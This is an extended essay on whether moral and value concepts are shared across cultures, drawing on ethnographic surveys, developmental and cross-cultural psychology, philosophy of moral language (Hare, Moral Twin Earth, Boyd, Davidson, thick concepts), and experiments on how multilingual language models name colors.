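| Being brave (or generous, in the word counts) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Dividing resources fairly | 15 | 58 | 43 |

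The word counts greatly overestimate how often some norms appear. For family, the method flagged 579 paragraphs from the original societies, but human readers had found a family norm in only 110 of them. Alfano and colleagues argue that the method probably errs by a similar amount in the other 196 societies, so the true figures should be similar too. Their argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has coded those paragraphs by hand.

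A word count also cannot distinguish praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would receive the same score. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found several apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Among Greek shepherds, even the victims of an animal thief may admire him if he is not caught. These cases show that a heading such as "bravery" or "property" can cover different moral judgements, though they don't show that the !Kung despise courage or that the shepherds approve of theft in general.

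A deeper problem with both surveys is that ethnographers had already translated local ideas into English. One reported that the Kapauku of New Guinea call their idea of justice *uta-uta*, or "half-half", and thought it came very close to equity. A reader who sees only the word "equity" cannot check that comparison. Another wrote that the Orokaiva, also of New Guinea, have a word, *igege*, that one might translate as "moral law". He also listed what it forbids, including stealing a man's vegetables or canoe, usurping his fishing rights and taking his dog hunting. The list is better evidence than the translation because it shows that the Orokaiva object to familiar kinds of taking, whether or not *igege* means "moral".

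### Would it still be wrong if everyone allowed it?

To test for a shared category, researchers have to find out whether people treat some wrongs differently from others. The best-known method comes from Turiel, whose work with children began in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter describes an act, such as pushing a child off a swing, and asks a child whether it is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another place or time. The experimenter classes the judgement as moral if the child answers yes to these questions, and as conventional if the child thinks permission or a change of place would make the act acceptable.

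Most children distinguish moral rules from social conventions by the age of four, and researchers have found this distinction in several countries and religious groups. Children usually say hitting is wrong because it hurts someone, but explain rules about clothes or forms of address by appealing to custom or authority. Turiel concluded that morality concerns harm, justice and rights.

But Turiel borrowed the test's criteria from philosophers who had never agreed that all moral judgements meet them. The experiments therefore do not show that the difference children notice is the one English speakers mark with the word "moral", or that people everywhere draw the line in the same place.

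The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged Turiel with evidence from Bhubaneswar, in India. Hindu participants thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly, and their answers suggested that they saw this as more than a convention. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indians believed fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and so lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. If that is why they objected, both groups may condemn harm and disagree only about what causes it.

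The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. One story described a family that ate its dog after a car killed it. People in Recife, Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral violations, though social class made a bigger difference than city. Haidt's test for a moral violation asked whether the person should be punished, but people also punish breaches of convention.

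Participants can also see harm in acts that appear harmless. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that Americans thought it wrong to spit in one's own water glass at a dinner party even if the host allowed it. He took this as evidence that disgust can make a rule seem more than conventional. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 71 percent of participants said the spitting affected the other guests.

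There is also some doubt about whether Turiel's criteria hold for harmful acts. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people judged wrongs less severely if they had happened long ago or far away, or if authorities accepted them. The acts included serious adult offenses, unlike the playground incidents in most earlier studies. If approval or distance makes even grave harm seem less wrong, the criteria may not identify a separate class of offenses. Critics have challenged this study's methods too, and the cross-cultural question remains open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

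### Punches, flags and noodles in Ulaanbaatar

Researchers in Mongolia have collected both examples of a moral word and judgements of acts, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, gave 266 students in Ulaanbaatar short stories about local characters. Ten stories covered the five domains that Haidt's moral foundations theory then recognized, and two described breaches of convention. Each student read two stories of the same kind. Students who called an act wrong then answered two questions like Turiel's: whether it would still be wrong if a respected authority accepted it, and whether it would still be wrong if a whole country did. The percentages in the table come from the published counts.

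| Act | Domain | Wrong (%) | Still wrong in both cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger for fun | Harm | 95 | 79 |
| Calling a girl ugly | Harm | 93 | 81 |
| Never repaying a friend's loan | Fairness | 100 | 78 |
| Stealing a sheep | Fairness | 94 | 69 |
| Cleaning a toilet with the Mongolian flag | Authority | 95 | 81 |
| Using the Dalai Lama's picture for target practice | Authority | 52 | 40 |
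| Marrying a Chinese man and giving up citizenship | Loyalty | 50 | 36 |
| Abandoning companions to armed men | Loyalty | 79 | 57 |
| Eating one's dead dog | Purity | 79 | 53 |
| Relieving oneself in a temple | Purity | 74 | 62 |
| Eating noodles by hand | Convention | 66 | 44 |
| Addressing a professor informally | Convention | 85 | 56 |

Berniūnas and colleagues conclude that Mongolians moralize all five domains, because most students who called each act wrong also gave the moral pattern of answers. But about two-thirds of those who objected to eating noodles by hand also gave that pattern, about the same share as for eating the dog. When the researchers compared whole domains, only harm and fairness differed significantly from convention. With about 40 to 50 students per domain, the study could have missed smaller differences. Still, it gives better evidence for a division between harm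 or cheating and everything else than for five separate moral domains.

Mongolian students who judged particular acts were especially firm that punching, insults, theft and unpaid debts were wrong, even though the free lists that Berniūnas collected could make harm look marginal to Mongolian ideas of wrongdoing. This contrast is the closest parallel to the container experiment.

The parallel is imperfect because nobody asked the students which acts were alike. Some students also seem to have misunderstood a question about the flag and imagined a Mongolian using it abroad, so that question's high score is unreliable. The questions about harm and fairness had to be translated too. All 34 students who firmly condemned the punch said it was both harmful and unfair, although English speakers would rarely call an unprovoked punch "unfair". The Mongolian wording may have been closer to "unjust",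 or the students may have used both questions to say that the punch was bad.

### How much intentions count

People who share a norm can still disagree about who has broken it. American and European law treats a deliberate injury more severely than an accident. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) asks whether people elsewhere judge only actions and outcomes. Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, tested this in eight small-scale societies and two Western communities. They described offenses such as theft, violence and poisoning a water supply, and varied whether the person had acted deliberately.

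People in all ten societies gave intentions some weight in moral judgements, but how much varied greatly. Intentions mattered most in the Western communities and least on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. Many Hadza and Himba participants judged poisoning the water supply extremely bad even when it was accidental. The ten societies therefore shared a norm against such harm but differed in how they assigned blame for it. A similar difference may explain why Mopan speakers reportedly count an honest mistake as lying.

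People can understand intentions well and still give them little weight in a moral judgement. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, examined beliefs about incest in Madagascar, where people expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community has to help repair the damage, and innocent people may suffer. But the same people understand well how intentions affect blame, even in cases of incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that these people are thinking about both the couple's guilt and a threat to society. If an experimenter asks only "how bad was it?", some participants may answer about guilt and others about the consequences.

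People can also disagree about who lives up to a norm they share. Smith and Apicella (2020), in *Hadza hunter-gatherers disagree on perceptions of moral character*, asked Hadza people to judge others in their camps and found little agreement about who had good character. They may have seen different behavior or cared about different virtues. The result does not show that the Hadza lack shared standards, but such disagreement would make it hard to learn what "good person" means in a camp by looking only at whom people call good.

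### Questionnaires about fairness and wisdom

In many studies, people say how far they agree with general statements instead of judging particular acts. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire treated fairness as one thing. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari et al., 2023) revised it with data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality, a concern for equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, a concern that people get what they deserve. Answers about the two form separate groups, so someone who strongly favors one need not favor the other.

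If English "fair" covers two concerns, another language could easily have a separate word for each and no word that covers both. People also disagree about which concern should take priority. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one person did three times as much work as another. The one who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

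However, psychologists wrote the statements, so participants' answers could only show how those particular statements fit together. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (2024) raises this worry about using a questionnaire based on one set of foundations in every culture. If people in some community cared most about an obligation that no statement mentioned, the questionnaire would miss it. The revision is therefore good evidence that people distinguish equality from desert, but weak evidence that these six foundations are the main divisions of morality everywhere.

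Research on wisdom has the same limitation. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,700 people to compare individuals, such as a scientist, a teacher and a politician, who faced a difficult choice. Two dimensions recurred, one involving logical thinking and emotional control and the other involving caring and listening. People associated both with wisdom, but the first more strongly. The concept of a wise person therefore seems to have a similar structure in places with very different traditions. This fits Saucier and colleagues' finding that "wise" appeared in 11 of the 12 dictionaries they searched. But Rudnev and colleagues chose the traits, so they could have missed a local component of wisdom.

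### Shared values in a different order

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has studied people's priorities by asking them how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. He grouped the values into ten types, including benevolence (care for people one knows), power, tradition and self-direction. A statistical map places two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. In many countries, the ten types form roughly the same circle on this map. Benevolence lies near universalism (concern for all people and nature) and opposite power. Self-direction lies opposite conformity and tradition.

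The same values keep ending up opposite each other. This pattern is more informative than any single opposition, since some value has to be farthest from benevolence on any map. It suggests that people everywhere find it hard to pursue certain values together, whichever they prefer. A person who puts power first and a person who puts benevolence first can both fit the same circle.

Countries differ in which values they emphasize, but only within limits. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value hierarchies across cultures*, found that benevolence usually ranked first, with self-direction and universalism also near the top and power at or near the bottom. Countries therefore agree to some extent on priorities as well as structure. However, people may rate benevolence highly because it sounds admirable, and their ratings do not measure what they would give up for it.

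Answers to more concrete questions are similarly mixed. Curry and colleagues cite a survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that found general agreement about the relative seriousness of various offenses. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In every country, people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley toward one person than to push someone in front of it. But the strength of these preferences varied, and people were less willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is harder to form new relationships.

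Priorities seem least settled when two accepted duties conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others put the group first, although they could not measure this. In another comment on their study, the philosopher David Wong recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Both views are compatible with theft being wrong and fathers deserving loyalty. If thinkers in one tradition can rank the same duties differently, we should not expect a single ranking to hold for a whole culture, let alone for humanity.

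### Agreement that does not depend on the questionnaire

The objection that researchers import their own concepts is strongest against the questionnaires. Schwartz's circle and the six moral foundations could each describe how people everywhere respond to a particular set of statements, even if no community would describe its own values that way. The objection also applies to the category Turiel's test is supposed to find, since psychologists chose the criteria and usually the acts.

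It has less force against the norms on harm and theft. Theft was the most common example of bad behavior in Purzycki's eight communities, where people had no list of acts to choose from. The ethnographer who recorded the Orokaiva prohibitions on taking vegetables and canoes was not testing a theory of cooperation, and the Mongolian students judged a punch and a stolen sheep without seeing the word *yos surtakhuun*. Each source has its own weaknesses, but a single mistake is unlikely to explain all three findings. Most communities probably condemn unprovoked violence and theft against their own members, however they classify these acts and whatever exceptions they allow.

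The likely cause is social, because a group whose members freely hurt and robbed one another would struggle to live together. Game theory suggests that other creatures that compete for food and territory would face similar problems, and many animals do leave disputed things with whoever had them first. But Bloom doubts that rats and dogs have notions such as right and wrong, although they cooperate and react to others that fail to cooperate. An animal may leave another's food alone simply because it expects a fight. A nonhuman learner might therefore discover that respecting possession avoids conflict and still not acquire the idea that theft is wrong.

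## Philosophical arguments about translating "good"

Almost every comparison of values across languages depends on someone deciding that a foreign word means "good" or "wrong". Philosophers have asked what would make such a decision correct. If a word means "good" because of the things people apply it to, then finding such a word in every sampled language shows some agreement about which things are good. The finding may show no such agreement if the word means "good" because of what people do when they say it.

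### The missionary and the cannibals

Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, imagined a missionary who lands on a cannibal island with a grammar book. By coincidence, the islanders' most general word of praise is also "good". The missionary uses it for people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders use it for bold people who collect many scalps. They find his choices odd, but they understand that he is commending those people.

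Suppose instead that "good" only described people, as "red" describes things. *Disagreement and the Semantics* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) quotes Hare's point that the missionary's word would then mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean "productive of maximum scalps". If the missionary called gentle people good and the islanders denied it, they would not be disagreeing, any more than two people disagree if one says a river bank is muddy and the other says a savings bank is clean. Hare thinks they plainly do disagree. The two words must therefore share a meaning, and the only meaning they seem to share is commendation.

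Hare accepted that value words describe as well as commend. In an English village, listeners may understand "a good man" to mean that someone is sober and pays his debts. But Hare thought the commending function was primary, because it stays the same when people's standards change.

Color words work differently. Berinmo and English speakers draw some color boundaries in different places, but nobody concludes that one group is wrong about the colors, only that their words differ. If Hare is right, translators match color words by the colors they cover and value words by what speakers use them for. The presence of "good" in all the languages sampled so far might then show only that people everywhere commend things, not that they commend the same things.

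One difficulty is that people often say "good" without commending anything. Someone who despises gambling can call a card player "good at playing poker", one of the constructions Mankowitz analyzes. The philosopher Peter Geach raised a more general problem. Someone who says "If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad" has not condemned tormenting the cat. But "bad" must mean the same there as in "Tormenting the cat is bad", or we could not combine the two sentences to conclude that getting your brother to do it is bad. Hare replied that what speakers do with a word in plain statements can determine its meaning, even if they don't do it in every sentence. Philosophers still disagree about whether this kind of reply works.

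A language with no general word of commendation would count against Hare's view, as would bilingual speakers who regularly treated disputes about what is good as mere differences in vocabulary. In the eight communities where people listed the behavior of a good person, they most often named generosity, helpfulness and honesty, so real peoples seem less divided than the missionary and the cannibals. This agreement does not refute Hare, because he needs only the possibility of such a division, and he can explain the agreement by saying that humans tend to commend similar things.

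### Moral Twin Earth

By the 1980s, some philosophers thought they could explain the disagreement on the island without appealing to commendation. They were moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts largely independent of what anyone thinks, and naturalists, who hold that these facts belong to the world that science studies. They took the word "water" as their model. People used it for centuries without knowing any chemistry, yet they were talking about H₂O, because that was the substance they were dealing with. According to a causal theory of reference, a word refers to whatever causes people's use of it in the right way.

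Richard Boyd extended this idea to moral words. In his view, "good" refers to the natural property that regulates its use, so that what people say about goodness tends to become approximately true of that property over time. The missionary and the islanders could both be talking about this property, and one side could be mistaken about it, just as people can talk about water while holding a false theory of it.

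Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replied by adapting a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", but most philosophers agree that their word has a different meaning from ours. So if we said that water is H₂O and they said that it is XYZ, both statements would be true.

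On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to argue about conduct, but different properties regulate the words. In the thought experiment, the properties on Earth are those described by a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their outcomes. On Moral Twin Earth they are those described by a deontological theory, which forbids some acts even when the outcome would be better. An Earthling might say it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling might deny it. A causal theory implies that they mean different things by "right" and so do not disagree, as with "water", but most readers think they do disagree.

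Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell a similar story about Martians. If humans and Martians met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morals. Horgan and Timmons call the causal theory "chauvinistic" because it builds one population's moral standards into the meanings of its words. They acknowledge that Hare had already argued for the same conclusion, but *The Hare-Horgan-Timmons argument against descriptivism* criticizes others in the debate for not mentioning his version.

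A realist could try to fix the meaning of moral words by what everyone accepts about them, such as that we ought not to do what is wrong, or that right acts show equal concern and respect. Humans and Martians might both accept these statements, so they could translate each other's moral words. But Horgan and Timmons object that such statements fit many incompatible moral theories and so cannot determine which property "right" refers to. A realist therefore has to either make meaning too local or leave it indeterminate. Horgan and Timmons doubt that any naturalist version of moral realism can avoid both problems.

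The problem may also arise between colleagues. Putnam described a member of his own philosophy department who thought all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Horgan and Timmons identify him as Robert Nozick. Putnam thought this view rested on an absolute right to property for which Nozick had no sufficient argument. Both men had thought carefully about the issue. If different standards regulated each man's use of "wrong", the causal theory would imply that they spoke different moral languages.

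The Moral Twin Earth argument relies heavily on the intuition that the twins disagree. Muñoz's *Moral Language and Moral Discovery* discusses Janice Dowell's objection that nobody is a competent speaker of Twin English, so our impressions of what its words mean may be poor evidence. Horgan and Timmons defend such intuitions against another critic, Jorn Sonderholm, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

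Real languages have an advantage here because some people speak two of them. Researchers could tell bilingual speakers about a student in Beijing who says that killing is not *bu daode* and a student in Vancouver who says that killing is immoral, then ask whether the two disagree. They might well say no, since the Beijing students who rejected *bu daode* for killing still called it wrong. In that case, the two terms would be more like "water" on the two planets than like "good" on the island. The same speakers might give a different answer about the usual translations of "good" or "wrong". Their answers would show which real value words keep their meaning when people apply them differently. They could not show whether Moral Twin Earth is possible, or what a theory of reference should imply about it, because that case is stipulated rather than drawn from human languages.

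Plunkett and Sundell question whether people must mean the same thing by their words in order to disagree. Two people who argue about whether waterboarding is torture may define "torture" differently and still have a real dispute about how to use the word, because what we count as torture matters a great deal. If the missionary and the islanders have this kind of dispute, their words for "good" could differ in meaning.

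Even then, a practical conflict would remain. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what is "right" in the local sense, but still has to decide which to consult when she acts. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* argues against applying a causal theory to the normative concepts in a single person's thought. Because this argument doesn't depend on disputes between people, a critic cannot dismiss it merely by showing that speakers can disagree while using words in different senses.

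### Goodness as a cluster of properties

Boyd regards goodness as a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. No single feature makes a bird a robin, and a robin may be albino or unable to fly, but robins share many features because they have common ancestors and interbreed.

According to Boyd, the things that meet important human needs form a similar cluster. They include health, love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, and artistic expression. In moderation they support one another. For example, someone with friends has people to work with and people who can help her when she is ill. Education, mutual respect and democratic politics can strengthen these connections. Boyd counts acts and institutions as good to the extent that they promote the cluster.

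This would explain how two peoples could have very different ideas of a good person and still be talking about the same thing. The islanders might notice what courage contributes to a community, while the missionary notices what gentleness does. The islanders would presumably still be wrong to think that collecting scalps makes someone good.

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the Moral Twin Earth objection never applied to Boyd's theory, because the theory includes an epistemic constraint on reference. The passage from Boyd that Horgan and Timmons quote does include something like this constraint. It requires that users of a word normally have roughly accurate ways of recognizing clear instances of the kind it refers to, and that their beliefs about the kind tend to become more accurate. Stipulating only that different properties cause the twins' talk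 therefore does not show that their words refer to different things.

Unlike the thought experiments, Boyd's proposal makes claims that researchers can test. It would gain support if people in unrelated communities called many of the same things good, if those things tended to sustain one another, and if communities' judgements became more alike as they learned more about human needs. The lists of good behavior offer mild support, since the qualities people named most often all make cooperation easier. Schwartz's circle of values offers less, because some of the things people value, such as self-direction and tradition, seem to conflict. Boyd could reply that his cluster consists of what meets people's needs, not whatever they rate highly.

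Even complete success would make goodness natural only for humans, because human needs hold the cluster together. Martians with different needs might have a different cluster, and Horgan and Timmons would again ask why we could argue with them about what is good.

### Reference magnets

Another reply draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who suggested that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark deeper similarities between things. On this view, a word refers to the property that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. Philosophers call such properties reference magnets. For example, people who first used the word "gold" probably applied it to some pieces of pyrite by mistake, so the category "gold or pyrite" fits their usage better than "gold" does. Their word still referred only to gold because gold is the more natural category.

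Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson apply this idea to morality. They note that central moral words seem to keep the same reference across large differences in use, whereas many descriptive words do not. If moral rightness is a reference magnet, both planets' words could refer to it even though their inhabitants judge many acts differently, and the inhabitants of at least one planet would be making mistakes. They also offer an explanation of why moral words merely seem so stable, for readers who doubt that properties come in degrees of naturalness.

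In *Normative Reference Magnets*, J. R. G. Williams (2018) explains this stability differently. On his account, the correct interpretation of a person is roughly the one that makes her thoughts and actions most reasonable. Suppose that the people of some planet blame anyone they judge to have done something "wrong". If blame is appropriate for moral wrongdoing, taking their word to mean "morally wrong" makes the best sense of what they do. This explanation relies on a moral assumption about when blame is appropriate, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that there are moral truths.

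A reference magnet is different from a concept that is natural for any learner. The magnet theory concerns what a word refers to, and people can refer to something they are bad at recognizing, so the theory does not predict that languages will agree about which acts are wrong. If Beijing and Western students disagreed about whether spitting was wrong, a supporter could say that both groups were talking about moral wrongness and that one of them was mistaken. Differences in use therefore cannot refute the theory, which is meant to explain how reference could stay the same despite them.

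Evidence about the stability itself would be more useful. If bilingual speakers treated differences over "wrong" exactly as they treat differences over "blue", as facts about two vocabularies, there would be much less for reference magnets to explain.

### How much agreement a translation needs

Hare assumed that the grammar book was right, but Donald Davidson asked how anyone could write such a book. He imagined a radical interpreter, who has to work out an unknown language with no dictionary and no bilingual speakers. She can observe what people say and when they say it. But to work out what their words mean, she has to assume something about their beliefs, and she can't discover those beliefs without knowing what the words mean.

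Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that most of what people believe is true, judging by what she herself believes. If they say the same thing whenever it rains, she guesses that it means "It's raining" rather than that they are constantly wrong about the weather. She may later find that some of their beliefs are false, but she can identify these only because she already agrees with them about so much else. In later essays Davidson argued that the same holds for values, since an interpreter can't understand what people do unless she finds their desires intelligible.

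Whoever wrote the grammar book must have heard the islanders use their word for "good" to describe food they wanted, knives they kept or hunters they rewarded. To recognize this as commending, he had to assume that they, like him, preferred eating to starving and sharp knives to blunt ones. So he and the islanders had to agree that many things were good before anyone could discover that they disagreed about scalps.

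If Davidson is right, lexicographers could not write a dictionary without some of the agreement they find. If a fieldworker translated a word as "good" and then found that speakers applied it to nothing she considered good, she would conclude that she had mistranslated it. So the lack of reports of a language whose word for "good" applies to nothing we consider good tells us little about whether one could exist. The same argument implies that we would share some values with any Martians we could understand. But this only weakly supports the idea that values are natural for any learner, because we would never count Martians who shared none of our values as having a word for "good".

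But charity doesn't require agreement about any particular subject. Agreement about food, tools and the weather might be enough to start a translation, and the interpreter could then find that people disagree with her about property or revenge. The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle that would require even less agreement. Under it, an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that make sense for people in their circumstances, even if she thinks the beliefs are false. Neither principle explains why people in so many communities gave theft as an example of bad behavior, since an interpreter could have translated their words even if they had given other answers.

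### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

Hare's approach suggests that we could separate a thick concept such as "cruel" into a description, perhaps "causing suffering for its own sake", and an expression of disapproval. An outsider could then learn the description alone and apply "cruel" as well as anyone. McDowell argued against assuming that this separation is always possible. He doubted that outsiders could predict the use of such words without understanding their evaluative point.

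Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the acts it covers have nothing in common that an outsider could identify in non-evaluative terms. Cruelty may be an example. Starving a dog, ignoring a child for a week and making a truthful remark at a funeral can all be cruel, while a surgeon may cause more pain than any of these without being cruel.

Even if cruelty is shapeless, it still depends on non-evaluative facts. Two acts that were alike in every non-evaluative respect, including their motives and circumstances, could not differ in cruelty. In principle, then, someone could list every possible cruel act in non-evaluative terms. Shapelessness is the claim that this list would be endless and would have no pattern that helped an outsider predict the next item.

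Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that such a concept would be impossible to learn. Children hear a limited number of examples and then apply the word to acts they have never seen, usually in the same way as the adults around them. If the examples had nothing in common, this success would be inexplicable. Children must therefore pick up some pattern, even if nobody can say what it is, just as they follow rules of grammar they cannot state.

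The argument shows that human learners can find a pattern, but not that every possible learner could. Simon Blackburn pointed out that it is notoriously hard to describe to someone with no sense of humor what people in our culture find funny. Children nevertheless learn to use "funny" because they laugh at many of the same things as adults. They might learn "cruel" similarly, by drawing on shared reactions to suffering. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that "tends to horrify humans" is itself a non-evaluative pattern. But an outsider who relied on that pattern would be predicting people's reactions, so "cruel" would still be natural only for humans.

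To test whether a particular thick word is shapeless, researchers could show people examples of acts that speakers of another language do and do not describe with it, without revealing that the word praises or condemns. If the learners then classified new acts as native speakers do, the word would have a pattern that these outsiders could find. The result would not settle the question for non-human outsiders, since the participants might be relying on reactions they shared with the native speakers. Tests of language models raise the same question. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the examples might be too few or might omit a relevant feature, as color chips omit freshness.

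Some value words may be easier than others for an outsider to learn without sharing the values behind them. Coleman and Kay's three elements account for much of how English speakers use "lie". None of the three is evaluative, so an outsider who saw nothing wrong with lying could probably learn the word. "Cruel" looks harder to learn this way, because the definition "causing suffering for its own sake" leaves out cruelty that comes from carelessness, such as a jailer's neglect or a thoughtless remark.

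### Bernard Williams on thick concepts

Bernard Williams, who made the term "thick concept" widely known in 1985, thought that such concepts belong to particular ways of life. His examples include treachery, brutality and courage, and he thought that applying such a word usually gives people a reason to act. Like McDowell, he thought that an observer has to grasp the evaluative point of a thick concept to follow its use, but he added that she does not have to share it. An anthropologist can learn exactly which acts a community considers dishonorable without wishing to live by its code of honor.

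Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members share the same thick concepts and never question them. He thought such people could have ethical knowledge, since they apply their concepts carefully and correct one another's mistakes. If they began to ask whether they ought to live by these concepts, they might stop using them and so lose that knowledge. Thin concepts such as "right" and "ought" are better able to survive such questioning because they imply so little about how to live.

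The dictionary surveys only partly fit the pattern this suggests, in which thin concepts are widespread and thick ones are local. Thick concepts such as disobedience and stinginess recur about as widely as "good" and "bad", and "immoral", often classed as thin, has no single Chinese equivalent. Williams could accept that some thick concepts are common, since a concept can depend on social life without depending on one particular kind of society. His view would be harder to defend if peoples with very different institutions applied the same detailed concept of honor or courage to the same acts.

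Williams also doubted that agreement in ethics could mean what it means in science. When scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that they have discovered how things are, and that investigators quite unlike us could discover the same thing. He thought that any explanation of convergence on an ethical outlook would have to mention human beings and their social lives. If he is right, finding a value word with identical boundaries in every human language would not by itself show that it was natural for every kind of learner, since we would also need to know why the languages agreed.

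## Language models trained on many languages

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing, often in dozens of languages. Unlike a person, it has no body and had no childhood. Researchers can ask the same model the same question in Hindi and in Spanish, and measure what happens inside the network as it answers.

A language model trained on many languages can show whether human text contains enough information for a learner to acquire a category. But it cannot show that a learner would form the category without our words, just as a blind person's knowledge that red is nearer to orange than to green does not show that they would have formed those categories without hearing others talk about color.

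The languages in one model are not independent cases either, which is an extreme form of Galton's problem. If a model treats "bad" and its Hindi translation alike, it may be applying to Hindi what it learned from English. Failures can be more informative, because a category that models learn poorly from text may depend on something people rarely write down.

### Color names in English

Color is a good place to start because researchers know how people name the same colors in many languages. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models on the 330 chips of the World Color Survey. For every chip, each model had to choose an English name from a fixed list. Some models received a picture of the color, while others received only three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen needs to display it.

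No model matched English speakers exactly. Gemini 2.0 and one version of Gemma 3 came close, but a Llama model more than twice the size of that Gemma model did not. Two other models produced categories closer to those of small, unwritten languages in the survey than to those of English. The models were probably not imitating these languages, because their training text can have included very little of them. But the resemblance might be accidental, since a model could produce similar categories by merging a few English ones.

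Models did badly when the numbers came from CIELAB, the color space based on human perception. A learner with human color perception should find CIELAB easier than screen codes. The models probably did better with screen codes because web pages often print these codes beside color names. If so, they learned what people write about color codes rather than how colors look.

### Color names in other languages

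Early models changed their color names to suit the language of the prompt. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) tested this with GPT models, and Imel and Zaslavsky report that models of that period could recover both the English and the Russian naming systems from color codes. The match with human naming was imperfect, as GPT-4 most often chose "turquoise" for 46 color chips, while people most often chose it for only 15.

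Later work covers more languages and shows larger gaps. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 colors to small models that process both images and text, asked in ten languages what each color was called, and counted the names that every model used. Chinese had 22 such names and English had 21, but Spanish had only 13, and French, Italian and Portuguese had six or seven each.

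French speakers use more than seven color names. *Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimated from naming experiments that they need 27 to cover the whole range of colors. The count of seven more likely reflects how little French the models had learned from. It also exaggerates the problem, since one model with poor French is enough to remove a name from the shared list.

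Mylonas and colleagues tested translation more directly. They collected names for 600 colors from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, a language of Namibia. Covering all the colors took 47 names in American English and only seven in Himba. The Himba word *burou* includes nine American English categories, among them teal, turquoise and navy blue.

In tests in August and September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 translated color names between these languages and gave the screen code for the best example of each translated word. The codes were mostly the same across languages. The model gave pure blue for English "blue", French *bleu* and Greek *ble*, although Greek speakers use *ble* for dark blue and have another basic word, *galazio*, for light blue.

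The model's examples differed from speakers' by an average of 28 for Himba and 17 to 19 for the other languages, on a scale where a difference above 10 is very large. The error for American English was 17, so most of the error in Greek and French cannot come from a failure to adapt to those languages. The request for a color code may have led the model to give the standard blue that programmers use. Even so, the model changed the word between languages without changing the category.

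Value words could have the same problem, and it would be harder to notice. A model might correctly translate "immoral" as *bu daode* and then apply the Chinese word only to acts that English speakers call immoral. A translation test would miss this error, so researchers would have to ask the model in Mandarin about spitting, killing and the other acts that Buchtel and colleagues asked students in Beijing about.

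The form of the question affects models' answers as well as people's. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested kinship terms in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term from a list in 91 percent of cases, but gave an acceptable term in only 36 percent when it had to supply one itself. Similarly, Beijing students accepted *bu daode* as a description of killing far more often than Chinese speakers offered killing as an example of it. A model that does well on a multiple-choice test may therefore recognize a local category but rarely use it.

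### Invented words passed from model to model

Models that name colors well might only be copying English. To test whether they also have biases of their own, Imel and Zaslavsky used models to repeat the experiment in which chains of people learned color categories from one another. They randomly assigned between two and 14 made-up words to the 330 chips. In each round, a model was given a small sample of chips with their words and then labeled all 330. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The prompt described the chips with numbers it called "features" and never mentioned color.

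The random systems became more orderly with each round. After about four rounds, they were close to the best possible balance of simplicity and accuracy, as measured by the information bottleneck, and had become more like human color vocabularies. This happened with all four models tested, but only Gemini 2.0 ended with systems as varied in complexity as human ones. The other three ended with simple systems that had few categories.

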